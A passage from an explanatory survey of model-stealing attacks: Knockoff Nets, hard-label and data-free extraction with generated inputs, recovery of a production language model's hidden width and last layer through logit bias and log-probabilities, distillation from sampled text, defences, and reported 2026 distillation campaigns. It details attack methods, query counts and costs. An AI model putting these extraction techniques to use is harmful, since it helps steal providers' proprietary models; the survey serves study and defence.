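| Everyday objects | 9 | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| Crossings in satellite pictures | 2 | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.8% |

The copies trained on public images reached 93.7% to 99.2% of their victims' accuracy. But the attacker made 57 times as many queries as in the main Knockoff Nets experiments, and the victims had at most nine classes. The copies also had the same architecture as the victims and started from the same pretrained weights. When the task was to classify everyday objects, the public images were related to it, since ImageNet has many pictures of animals and vehicles.

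More surprisingly, an attacker can get better results from the victim's labels than from correct labels supplied by humans. On everyday objects, a model trained on the victim's labels reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for one trained on the correct labels for the same images. The victim had learned from images in the same collection as the test set, while the attacker's images came from a different collection. The victim's labels, including the wrong ones, probably passed on some of what it had learned about the test set's collection.

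Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied Microsoft's commercial service for recognizing emotions. Labelling the 3.4 million images through its API was cheap, at 342 dollars, and took almost four days. The copy reached 97.3% of the service's accuracy, but the service was right on only 35.1% of the test images and the copy on 34.1%. Two models that are wrong about two thirds of the time can have similar accuracy without agreeing on many images, so the experiment is poor evidence that the copy behaved like the original.

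In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison by running Knockoff Nets against five victim models, once with full probabilities and once with hard labels.

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Surrogate from probabilities | Surrogate from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech256) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
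| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

On birds, the surrogate lost two thirds of its accuracy when the victim returned only labels. The researchers explain that a single label leaves out more when there are many classes. That fits the two tasks with the most classes, but not the rest. The surrogate lost less than one point on 43 traffic signs but 17.5 points on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a loss the researchers wrongly group among the "low or zero" ones. The relevance of the query images to the victim's task may matter too. If the victim gives a photograph of a lorry a probability of 0.06 for one sparrow and 0.05 for another, the hard label trains the surrogate to treat the first sparrow as the correct answer, even though the difference is almost arbitrary.

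Atli and colleagues also found a larger loss on everyday objects than Orekondy and colleagues did for the same task. With hard labels, they kept 61% of the accuracy, while Orekondy and colleagues kept at least 76%. The accuracy lost without the probabilities is therefore uncertain even for one data set. These measurements are from 2018 and 2019, and current image classifiers may give different results. The experiments do show that hard labels can carry enough information for a good copy, at least when there are few classes or the attacker can make millions of queries.

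### Pretrained networks and related pictures

Atli and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether Knockoff Nets would threaten real services. They first repeated the attack under its original assumptions, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures and full probabilities, and largely confirmed the published results. Their surrogates reached 97% of the victim's accuracy on everyday objects and 91% on birds, but only 75% on eye disease.

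Atli and colleagues then replaced the pretrained victims with smaller networks trained from scratch. In the original experiments, both the victim and the surrogate began as networks trained on ImageNet, and the attacker's queries often came from ImageNet too. Such a surrogate starts with many of the victim's features and mainly has to learn how the victim combines them. For traffic signs, the new victim was right 91.5% of the time and its surrogate 54.5%, whereas the surrogate of the pretrained victim had reached 94.8%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 61.4%, though the new victim was only ten points less accurate than the old one.

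Atli and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the difference in architecture. But when they attacked the pretrained victims with a VGG-16 surrogate instead of a ResNet-34, the surrogate still reached 90.1% on traffic signs and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. A different architecture alone therefore has a limited effect, and the shared pretraining looks more important. The experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the new victims were also much shallower and trained with a different method.

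The surrogates' accuracy also depended on the choice of pictures. When Atli and colleagues used photographs of retinas as the pool for the other four victims, the surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet as the pool, the CIFAR-10 victim put few pictures in its classes "horse" and "deer", and the surrogate was weak on exactly those classes. It recognized 79% of horses, while the victim recognized 96%.

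These results make Knockoff Nets look less general than the original paper suggested, but they don't make extraction impractical. An attacker often knows what a service is for and can collect suitable pictures from search engines or data vendors. Atli and colleagues conclude that such an attacker could copy complex models effectively. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model stealing, still describes the typical attacker as having little or no access to the victim's training data and using substitute or generated inputs. Generated inputs remove the need for a pool of photographs, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that they raise the number of queries from thousands to millions.

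Knockoff Nets remains a standard test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the adaptive version. The attacker queries with a fifth of each data set, and the victim trains on a separate three fifths. Such closely related data favours the attacker, so the results don't show how well unrelated pictures work against a victim trained from scratch.

### Altering the answers

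A service that has to answer its customers can still defend its model, usually by output perturbation, which means adding deliberate errors to the probabilities it returns. In the earlier example, the service might return (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) instead of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The top class is still right, but the surrogate's gradient shrinks from (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) to (−0.05, 0, 0.05), and further training would move the surrogate's outputs towards the wrong probabilities.

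Honest users get the same wrong probabilities. A clinic that sends every image with a top probability below 0.60 to a doctor would now refer a case for which the model's original top probability was fairly high.

As long as the top class is right, an attacker can also ignore the altered probabilities and train on that class as a hard label, which gives the gradient (−0.60, 0.40, 0.20) as before. Against this attacker, perturbation that preserves the top class offers no more protection than returning the hard label alone. That may be a lot of protection for a classifier of 200 bird species but very little for one that recognizes traffic signs. Atli and colleagues say that defences that restrict or alter predictions may slow down the Knockoff Nets attack but do not ultimately prevent it.

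To go further, the service has to return some wrong labels. One proposal does this occasionally so that the owner can later recognize a stolen copy by the wrong labels it repeats. This doesn't prevent the copying, and the owner can only check for the mark if the thief offers the copy to the public. Atli and colleagues point out that wrong labels may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection, where a single one could let a harmful program through.

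One proposed countermeasure is to filter the queries. A second classifier, placed in front of the victim, learns to recognize pictures that belong to the victim's task. For the bird classifier, it caught 93% of the attacker's ImageNet pictures and let through 93% of legitimate ones, so 7% of honest queries would have been rejected or treated as suspicious. For traffic signs, both figures were 99%. For the classifier of 256 everyday objects, the filter was close to useless, because it caught 63% of the attacker's pictures and wrongly flagged 44% of the honest ones. The filter also fails against an attacker who has pictures that belong to the victim's task, since these look like any customer's queries.

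## Data-free extraction: copying a classifier with generated inputs

An attacker who has no suitable photographs can generate inputs instead. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) first measured how much the choice of photographs matters. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier and a classifier for SVHN (photographed house numbers), using up to 50,000 different images from each of several sources. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy.

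| Images sent to the victim | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5% accurate) | SVHN victim (96.2% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own training images | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, which has other classes but comes from the same source as CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | not tested |
| The other victim's training images | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

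Reading house numbers is easy enough that a copy trained on noise is fairly good. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on noise does no better than guessing, and only copies trained on closely related pictures come near the victim's accuracy. Truong and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on CIFAR-10 without any real pictures. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) presents a very similar attack, developed at about the same time.

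### Two networks with opposite aims

In both attacks, the attacker trains two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the surrogate classifies the image. The attacker also sends the image to the victim and measures how far the two predictions disagree. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed and adjust the generator's weights so that its images cause more disagreement.
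2. Keep the generator fixed, produce new images, and adjust the surrogate's weights so that it disagrees less with the victim.

The surrogate learns nothing from an image on which the models already agree, so the generator has to find images on which they still differ. As the surrogate improves on one kind of image, the generator has to move on to another. Both groups trained the surrogate five times for each generator update. Kariyappa and colleagues also retrained the surrogate on old images and answers, which requires no new queries. Without this, the surrogate tended to forget what it had learned, and its accuracy was 7.3% lower on average.

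The images don't need to look like anything. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between their generated images and CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Estimating a gradient from predictions

The surrogate's training is ordinary distillation. The victim's answer doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed target. Training the generator is harder, because changing the image changes the victim's answer too. If $L$ is the disagreement, $x$ the image and $\theta$ the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

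$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The attacker can calculate the second factor from the generator alone. The first factor depends on how the victim's output responds to each pixel, and an exact calculation would require the victim's weights. Both attacks estimate it by changing the image slightly, querying the victim again, and dividing the change in disagreement by the size of the step:

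$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\epsilon$ is the step, and $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are random directions of length one.

Suppose the victim sorts a number $x$ into one of two classes with log-odds of $x^2$, while the surrogate's log-odds are $x$. At $x = 1.5$, the victim's log-odds are 2.25 and the surrogate's are 1.5, so they disagree by 0.75. The attacker raises the input to 1.501 and queries again. The log-odds are now 2.253001 and 1.501, and the disagreement is 0.752001. Dividing the increase of 0.002001 by the step of 0.001 gives a slope of 2.001, close to the true value of 2. The generator should therefore produce larger inputs to increase the disagreement.

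The estimate relies on tiny differences between predictions. In the example, the victim's probabilities are 0.9047 and 0.9049. If the service rounded them to three decimal places, both would be 0.905, and only the surrogate's output would seem to change. The estimated slope would be −1, which would send the generator in the wrong direction. A larger step of 0.1 would fix this here, giving an estimate of 2.02.

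A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and estimating the slope for each number separately would take 3,072 extra queries per picture. By estimating slopes along random directions instead, the attacker can choose how many extra queries to make. Truong and colleagues used one direction, so a round of training took seven queries for each image in a batch: two to update the generator once and five to train the surrogate. Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions, which raised the total to sixteen queries per image. With batches of 128 images, each of their rounds took 2,048 queries, less than a third of which trained the surrogate.

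An estimate from one random direction out of so many is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, but it still points towards more disagreement, and this was enough for the attack to work. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction, and 20 million with ten. When they reversed the direction at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues also found one direction best for house numbers and clothing, but on CIFAR-10 they did better with ten. When they gave the attacker the exact gradient to test how much the estimation errors mattered, accuracy improved by 3.8% on average with limited query budgets, and negligibly with 30 million queries.

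### How to measure disagreement

Kariyappa and colleagues measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's probabilities $p_i$ and the surrogate's probabilities $q_i$:

$$L_{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For the surrogate, this has the same gradient as the loss in Knockoff Nets, $q - p$, which shrinks as the surrogate approaches the victim. The generator's gradient shrinks in much the same way, so the generator gets less guidance as the surrogate improves.

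Truong and colleagues instead added up the absolute differences between the victim's logits $v_i$ and the surrogate's logits $s_i$:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |v_i - s_i|$$

The slope of each term with respect to $s_i$ is 1 or −1, however small the difference. This loss raised the surrogate's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN.

The loss requires logits, but most services return probabilities. Taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits except for a constant removed by softmax. Truong and colleagues estimate this constant by assuming that the logits for each image average zero. For example, the logarithms of the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are −0.408, −1.406 and −2.408, which average −1.407. Subtracting this average gives estimated logits of 1, 0 and −1, up to rounding. If the real logits were 2, 1 and 0, each estimate would be too low by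 1. But in three common architectures, the average logit was so close to zero that the typical error was about 0.00002 or less. Using the logarithms without this correction gave errors of about 4 to 5 and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.2%.

### Accuracy and cost

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
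| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | SVHN | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |

The result on SVHN is less impressive than it looks, because random noise already gives 84.1%. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs the generator to produce a useful copy rather than one that guesses, but the 20 million queries would cost 20,000 to 40,000 dollars at one or two dollars per thousand predictions. An attacker who can find related pictures has little reason to generate them, because sending 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-100 would cost 50 to 100 dollars and produce a better surrogate, with 93.5% accuracy.

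The comparison looks more favourable to generated inputs in the tests by Kariyappa and colleagues, where MAZE beat Knockoff Nets on three of four victims. The widest margin was on clothing, where MAZE reached 82.9% and Knockoff Nets 47.26%, but for that task they gave Knockoff Nets only handwritten digits to send. On traffic signs, Knockoff Nets did slightly better than MAZE by sending CIFAR-10 pictures, which don't show traffic signs.

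A few real examples can replace many generated ones. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the victim's training images and also trained the generator to imitate them, the number of queries needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy fell from 30 million to 1.25 million for the traffic-sign classifier and to 10 million for CIFAR-10.

The MAZE results are also disputed. After MAZE's developers declined to share their code, Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack from its description and got only 45.6% on CIFAR-10. They used a different victim model and 20 million queries rather than 30 million, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. They also say that their own attack can be sensitive to its settings, and that their query counts exclude the queries used to find good settings.

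An attacker without real pictures also can't measure the surrogate's accuracy, and so doesn't know when to stop. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) shows how much the stopping point can matter. When the most accurate earlier data-free attack using only hard labels was run against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the surrogate's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. The accuracy fluctuated because each change to the generator gave the surrogate a different kind of image to learn from. The paper's own method trains the generator to keep some features of its images constant, which made the accuracy steadier and up to 10.3% higher.

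A service could limit the number of queries per customer, but Kariyappa and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. A filter that rejects pictures unrelated to the victim's task might work better against generated images than against natural photographs, since the generated images look so unlike real ones.

### When the victim returns only labels

Hard labels undermine the gradient estimate. In the one-dimensional example, the victim assigns 1.5 and 1.501 to the same class, so the second query gives no information about the slope. Kariyappa and colleagues suggested returning only labels as a defence, though they expected this to make the attack harder, not impossible.

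Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, measured the effect and proposed a way around the problem. They train two surrogates on the victim's answers and train the generator to find images on which the surrogates disagree, because at least one of them must then differ from the victim. The attacker knows both surrogates' weights, so it can calculate the generator's gradient exactly without extra queries. This cuts the queries per round from seven to five for each image in a batch. The table compares the method with that of Truong and colleagues, at 20 million queries for the two CIFAR tasks and 2 million for the others.

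| Victim's task | Victim | One surrogate, probabilities | One surrogate, labels | Two surrogates, probabilities | Two surrogates, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.20% | 95.33% | 93.87% | 95.72% | 95.43% |
| Traffic signs | 97.21% | 96.35% | 85.69% | 96.40% | 93.20% |
| Clothing | 93.84% | 85.17% | 48.91% | 91.17% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 68.40% | 91.34% | 78.72% |
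| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 6.91% | 45.32% | 9.77% |

Without probabilities, a single surrogate loses about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on clothing. Adding a second surrogate recovers much of this loss, but neither method comes close to copying the 100-class victim from labels. Beetham and colleagues suggest that their generator finds confusing images without spreading them evenly over the classes, which matters more when there are many classes. The generator also gets no reward for finding a mistake that both surrogates make in the same way.

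An attacker can also generate images that look more like real ones, instead of looking for disagreement. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) drew 50,000 pictures of random triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. They trained the generator to produce similar images that the surrogate would sort evenly into all the classes. With 8 million queries and only hard labels, they reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier hard-label method had used 4 billion queries and reached 50.18% on a comparable victim. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the shapes with photographs from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose to 92.06%. Photographs made a larger difference when the victim had to distinguish the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Against a victim with 78.52% accuracy, the shapes gave 43.56% and CIFAR-10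 photographs gave 72.83%.

### Fewer queries, with help from other people's pictures

Recent attacks are designed to make each query more useful. In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) train the generator to produce images close to the surrogate's decision boundaries, where the victim's label is most likely to differ from the surrogate's. They also flip or rotate images on which the two models agree and reuse the labels, which provides more training examples without more queries. The labels usually stay correct because such images tend to lie far from the victim's boundary.

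Generators trained in advance on real pictures have made extraction possible with far fewer queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that first trains the surrogate on pictures from an off-the-shelf image generator. The surrogate's accuracy was 84.22% with 10,000 queries and 87.8% with 200,000. If these figures are for CIFAR-10, as seems likely, 10,000 queries is about a thousandth of the number Truong and colleagues used to reach 85%. At one or two dollars per thousand, 10,000 queries would cost 10 to 20 dollars. *DiMEx* (2026) also uses a pretrained image generator and typically limits the attacker to fewer than 100,000 queries. It attributes much of the older attacks' query use to early queries on images that are little more than noise.

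These attacks are "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker doesn't collect any pictures. The image generator has already learned from other people's photographs, many of which probably show the kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. It may help less when the victim model classifies rare medical scans or industrial defects. Truong and colleagues thought attackers would most need generated inputs in such cases, because the data is hard to get.

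### What happens without predictions

Truong's and Kariyappa's attacks train the surrogate to reproduce the victim's predictions, and they compare predictions for slightly different images to find out how to improve the generator. If the victim returns nothing, the surrogate has no predictions to learn from, which would also stop Knockoff Nets. The attacker also can't calculate $L(x + \epsilon u) - L(x)$, because both terms contain the victim's output.

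With two surrogates, the generator can be trained without using the victim's predictions directly, but training the surrogates still requires them. Without those predictions, the surrogates would differ only because of their random starting weights, and images that revealed those differences would be useless for copying the victim. A pretrained image generator would still produce realistic pictures, but the attacker could not find out how the victim classifies them.

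In split federated learning, the server sends the client an exact gradient at every training step, so the client doesn't need to estimate one from pairs of queries. To copy the server's layers, however, the client has to train its surrogate on something other than predictions, such as the gradients themselves or correct labels for its own data.

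## Language models behind an API: hiding logits while returning text

A language model is in effect a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some vocabularies have 100,000 tokens. For a given text, the model computes a logit and a probability for every token that might come next. The service then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most customers only want the finished text, so a provider can sell it while hiding every logit and probability.

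In early 2024, Google and OpenAI returned some of the scores to customers who asked for them. Two groups showed at about the same time that these scores revealed part of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models almost exactly. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used much the same method to estimate the size of another.

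### Five logits from two numbers

The layers before the last one condense the text into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector $v$ by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row per token, and the result is the list of logits:

$$z = Wv$$

The length of the hidden vector, called the model's hidden width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, for example, the width ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

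Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and its last layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker sends three prompts. They produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) inside the model, but the attacker sees only the logits.

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
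| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The third column is twice the second minus the first. The attacker can work out these multipliers from tokens A and B alone, then correctly predict the logits of C, D and E. Any further prompt also gives a combination of the first two columns, because every column comes from a vector of only two numbers, so the attacker concludes that the hidden width is 2. With a real model, the attacker keeps sending prompts until every new list of logits is a combination of earlier ones, which takes slightly more prompts than the width.

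Real logits contain rounding errors, so the combinations are never exact. Both groups therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how far a set of lists spreads out in each independent direction. The spread falls sharply after the last real direction, where only rounding errors are left. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, whose widths are public, and their estimates were off by at most one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model turned out to use only 757 of its dimensions.

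The same logits also give the attacker most of the last layer. The first two columns of the table form a matrix $\tilde W$, which equals $WG$, where

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the two hidden vectors as its columns. The attacker knows $\tilde W$ but not $G$, and the logits can't settle the matter. A model with the last layer $WG$ and the hidden vector $G^{-1}v$ produces the same logits as the original, since $(WG)(G^{-1}v) = Wv$. The attacker has therefore recovered the layer up to a linear change of coordinates. The relations between tokens survive this change. In the original matrix, C's row (1, 1) is the sum of A's (1, 0) and B's (0, 1), and in the recovered one, (3, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, 1).

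### Pushing tokens into the top five

Carlini and colleagues knew of no provider that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before softmax. Customers use it to ban words or make others more likely, and an attacker can use it to bring any token into the top five.

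In the example, suppose the API returns only the top two log-probabilities. For the first prompt, C has the highest logit and D the lowest. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to D, which raises its logit from 0 to 10, and the API returns −0.0015 for D and −7.0015 for C. D is now 7 above C, and subtracting the bias of 10 shows that D's real logit is 3 below C's. The absolute values stay unknown, but the attack works as well with logits measured relative to one token.

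If the API returns five log-probabilities per answer and one is for the reference token, each query yields four new logits. Recovering all the logits for a single prompt then takes 25,000 queries with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An attacker who wants only the model's width can collect logits for just slightly more tokens than the width.

The table shows what the attack cost on five OpenAI models. OpenAI permitted the attack and confirmed all five widths, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

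| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After the best change of coordinates, the typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02. To keep the other three models' weights secure, the researchers did not recover their last layers.

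Finlayson and colleagues collected almost 6,000 full lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The spread dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th direction. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers would make the model look wider than it is. From that width, they guessed that the model used about seven billion parameters, as most known models of that width do. The first guess is shakier than it sounds, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

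### How much of the model this is

A last layer for 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 has about 410 million weights, which is 6% of a model with seven billion. An attacker can't do much with this layer alone, because it takes hidden vectors as input, and computing those requires all the other layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one, since the steps before the last layer are not linear. The result matters because the attack recovered exact information about a commercial model for a few dollars, whereas the equation solving of 2016 worked only on much simpler models.

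The recovered layer can also help identify a model. In the example, logits of 1 and 2 for A and B imply a logit of 3 for C, so a list that starts 1, 2, 4 must come from some other model. Finlayson and colleagues propose using this constraint as a signature. They took a list of logits from one saved version of a small open model and found that it fitted only that version, not the ones saved just before and after it in training. A customer could use the same test to find out whether a provider has changed its model without saying so.

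Knowing the combinations also reduces the number of queries an attacker needs for each new prompt. For a model with a width of 4,096, the logits of 4,096 tokens determine all the others, so the attacker can get the full list with about 800 queries instead of 20,000 or more. This helps anyone who wants complete probabilities for distillation.

### Restricting the scores

Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. According to the paper, a provider can remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. It can also refuse to return log-probabilities for queries that use a logit bias, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random errors to the logits would work too, but would make them less useful to honest users. The provider could also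 disguise the model's width by adding meaningless dimensions to the last layer, as the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

An attacker can still recover logits if the service hides log-probabilities but lets users set a logit bias. Suppose the service in the example returns only the top token, which is C for the first prompt. The attacker raises D's bias step by step, and the answer changes to D as soon as the bias exceeds 3, which again shows that D's logit is 3 below C's. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit and gave about five correct digits. With the top five log-probabilities, the attack took a quarter of a query per logit and was more precise. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the whole output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost 512 dollars with log-probabilities and 16,384 dollars without them. They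 thought OpenAI was relying on this cost difference for protection.

Removing the logit bias stops the known attacks, according to Finlayson and colleagues, although Carlini's group warned that other settings might also leak logits. The attacks fail because they need the scores of the same thousand or more tokens for every prompt, and an ordinary answer shows only whichever few tokens are likely for that prompt.

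APIs apparently still returned some scores two years later. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tests what an outsider could learn from the information a standard API returns, including a case with only the 20 largest logits. Even with only those 20, an outsider could guess features of the input that the query had not asked about better than chance. The experiment shows that logits can leak information about inputs, which is different from recovering weights. It models a typical API, so it doesn't establish which scores each provider returns for its current models.

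### Learning from sampled text

An attacker who wants the model's abilities needs none of these scores, because the text itself can serve as training data. If the victim answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the attacker trains the surrogate to give each of these tokens a high probability after the ones before it:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln q(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

An answer of 500 tokens thus provides 500 hard labels, each for a slightly longer text.

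These labels are more informative than the hard labels of an image classifier because the service draws them at random. In the example from Knockoff Nets, the victim's probabilities were (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the surrogate's were (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). Suppose these are probabilities for the next token and the attacker sends the same prompt ten times. On average, the victim returns the first token seven times, the second twice and the third once. The gradients for the three tokens are (−0.60, 0.40, 0.20), (0.40, −0.60, 0.20) and (0.40, 0.40, −0.80). Their average, weighted by these counts, is (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10), the same gradient that the full probabilities would give. An image classifier would return the first class all ten times, so the average would stay at (−0.60, 0.40, 0.20).

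Sampled text gives a noisy estimate of the model's token probabilities. An attacker rarely needs to repeat a prompt, because the noise also averages out over many similar passages. Token frequencies match the model's probabilities exactly only if the service samples from those probabilities unaltered, and many services can be set to favour the most likely tokens. Text is also a poor source for recovering the last layer, since a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million answers.

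Distillation from text copies the victim's behaviour but tells the attacker nothing definite about its architecture or weights. The surrogate has its own, and can be a very different model. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained three surrogates on a Qwen model's answers to mathematics and programming problems. The Qwen model had 397 billion parameters, while the surrogates had seven or eight billion and two of them came from other developers.

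Diao and colleagues tested a defence that changes the random draws but leaves the probabilities alone. In its simplest version, which ignores the content of the queries, every account gets the same random draws for its first query, a new shared set for its second, and so on. A user with one account notices nothing, because their answers are as varied as before. But an attacker who sends 1,000 queries from each of 50 accounts receives only 1,000 different answers, each 50 times. In theory, the gap between the surrogate's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so the defence would make this gap about seven times as large. The full version shares random draws only between queries with similar meanings. It made the surrogates worse at mathematics and programming, but an attacker can still learn from the answers that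 remain, and the defence does nothing against one who uses a single account.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table gives its figures. Agents here are systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps.

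| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

The total is close to the 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used to copy a ten-class classifier, but each of those queries returned ten numbers, while an exchange with Claude can return pages of text. The grading tasks allow a less direct form of copying, in which a developer can use Claude's grades as rewards to train another model to write answers that Claude would rate highly.

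Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from account and network data. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check them against its logs. The post includes no measurement of how much the exchanges improved the other companies' models, although Anthropic claims that their progress depended "in significant part" on American ones.

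Other providers have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google counted over 100,000 requests in one campaign against its Gemini model, and that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of such attacks in a memo to Congress.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) made the accusation official in advisory AA26-251A. According to WaterISAC's summary, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the agencies described campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, involving billions of tokens over millions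 of interactions. These figures probably overlap with Anthropic's, so they can't be added together. The agencies recommend that providers share intelligence and alter their answers to suspected distillers.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in itself, but objects when competitors use it in violation of its terms of service.

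Later in September, Anthropic made further claims about Moonshot. It said that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests on to Claude over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot used the answers to train its Kimi models, as The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports. If so, Moonshot had solved the problem that limited Knockoff Nets, which is finding inputs that suit the task, because a new version of Kimi has to do well on the questions Kimi's users ask.

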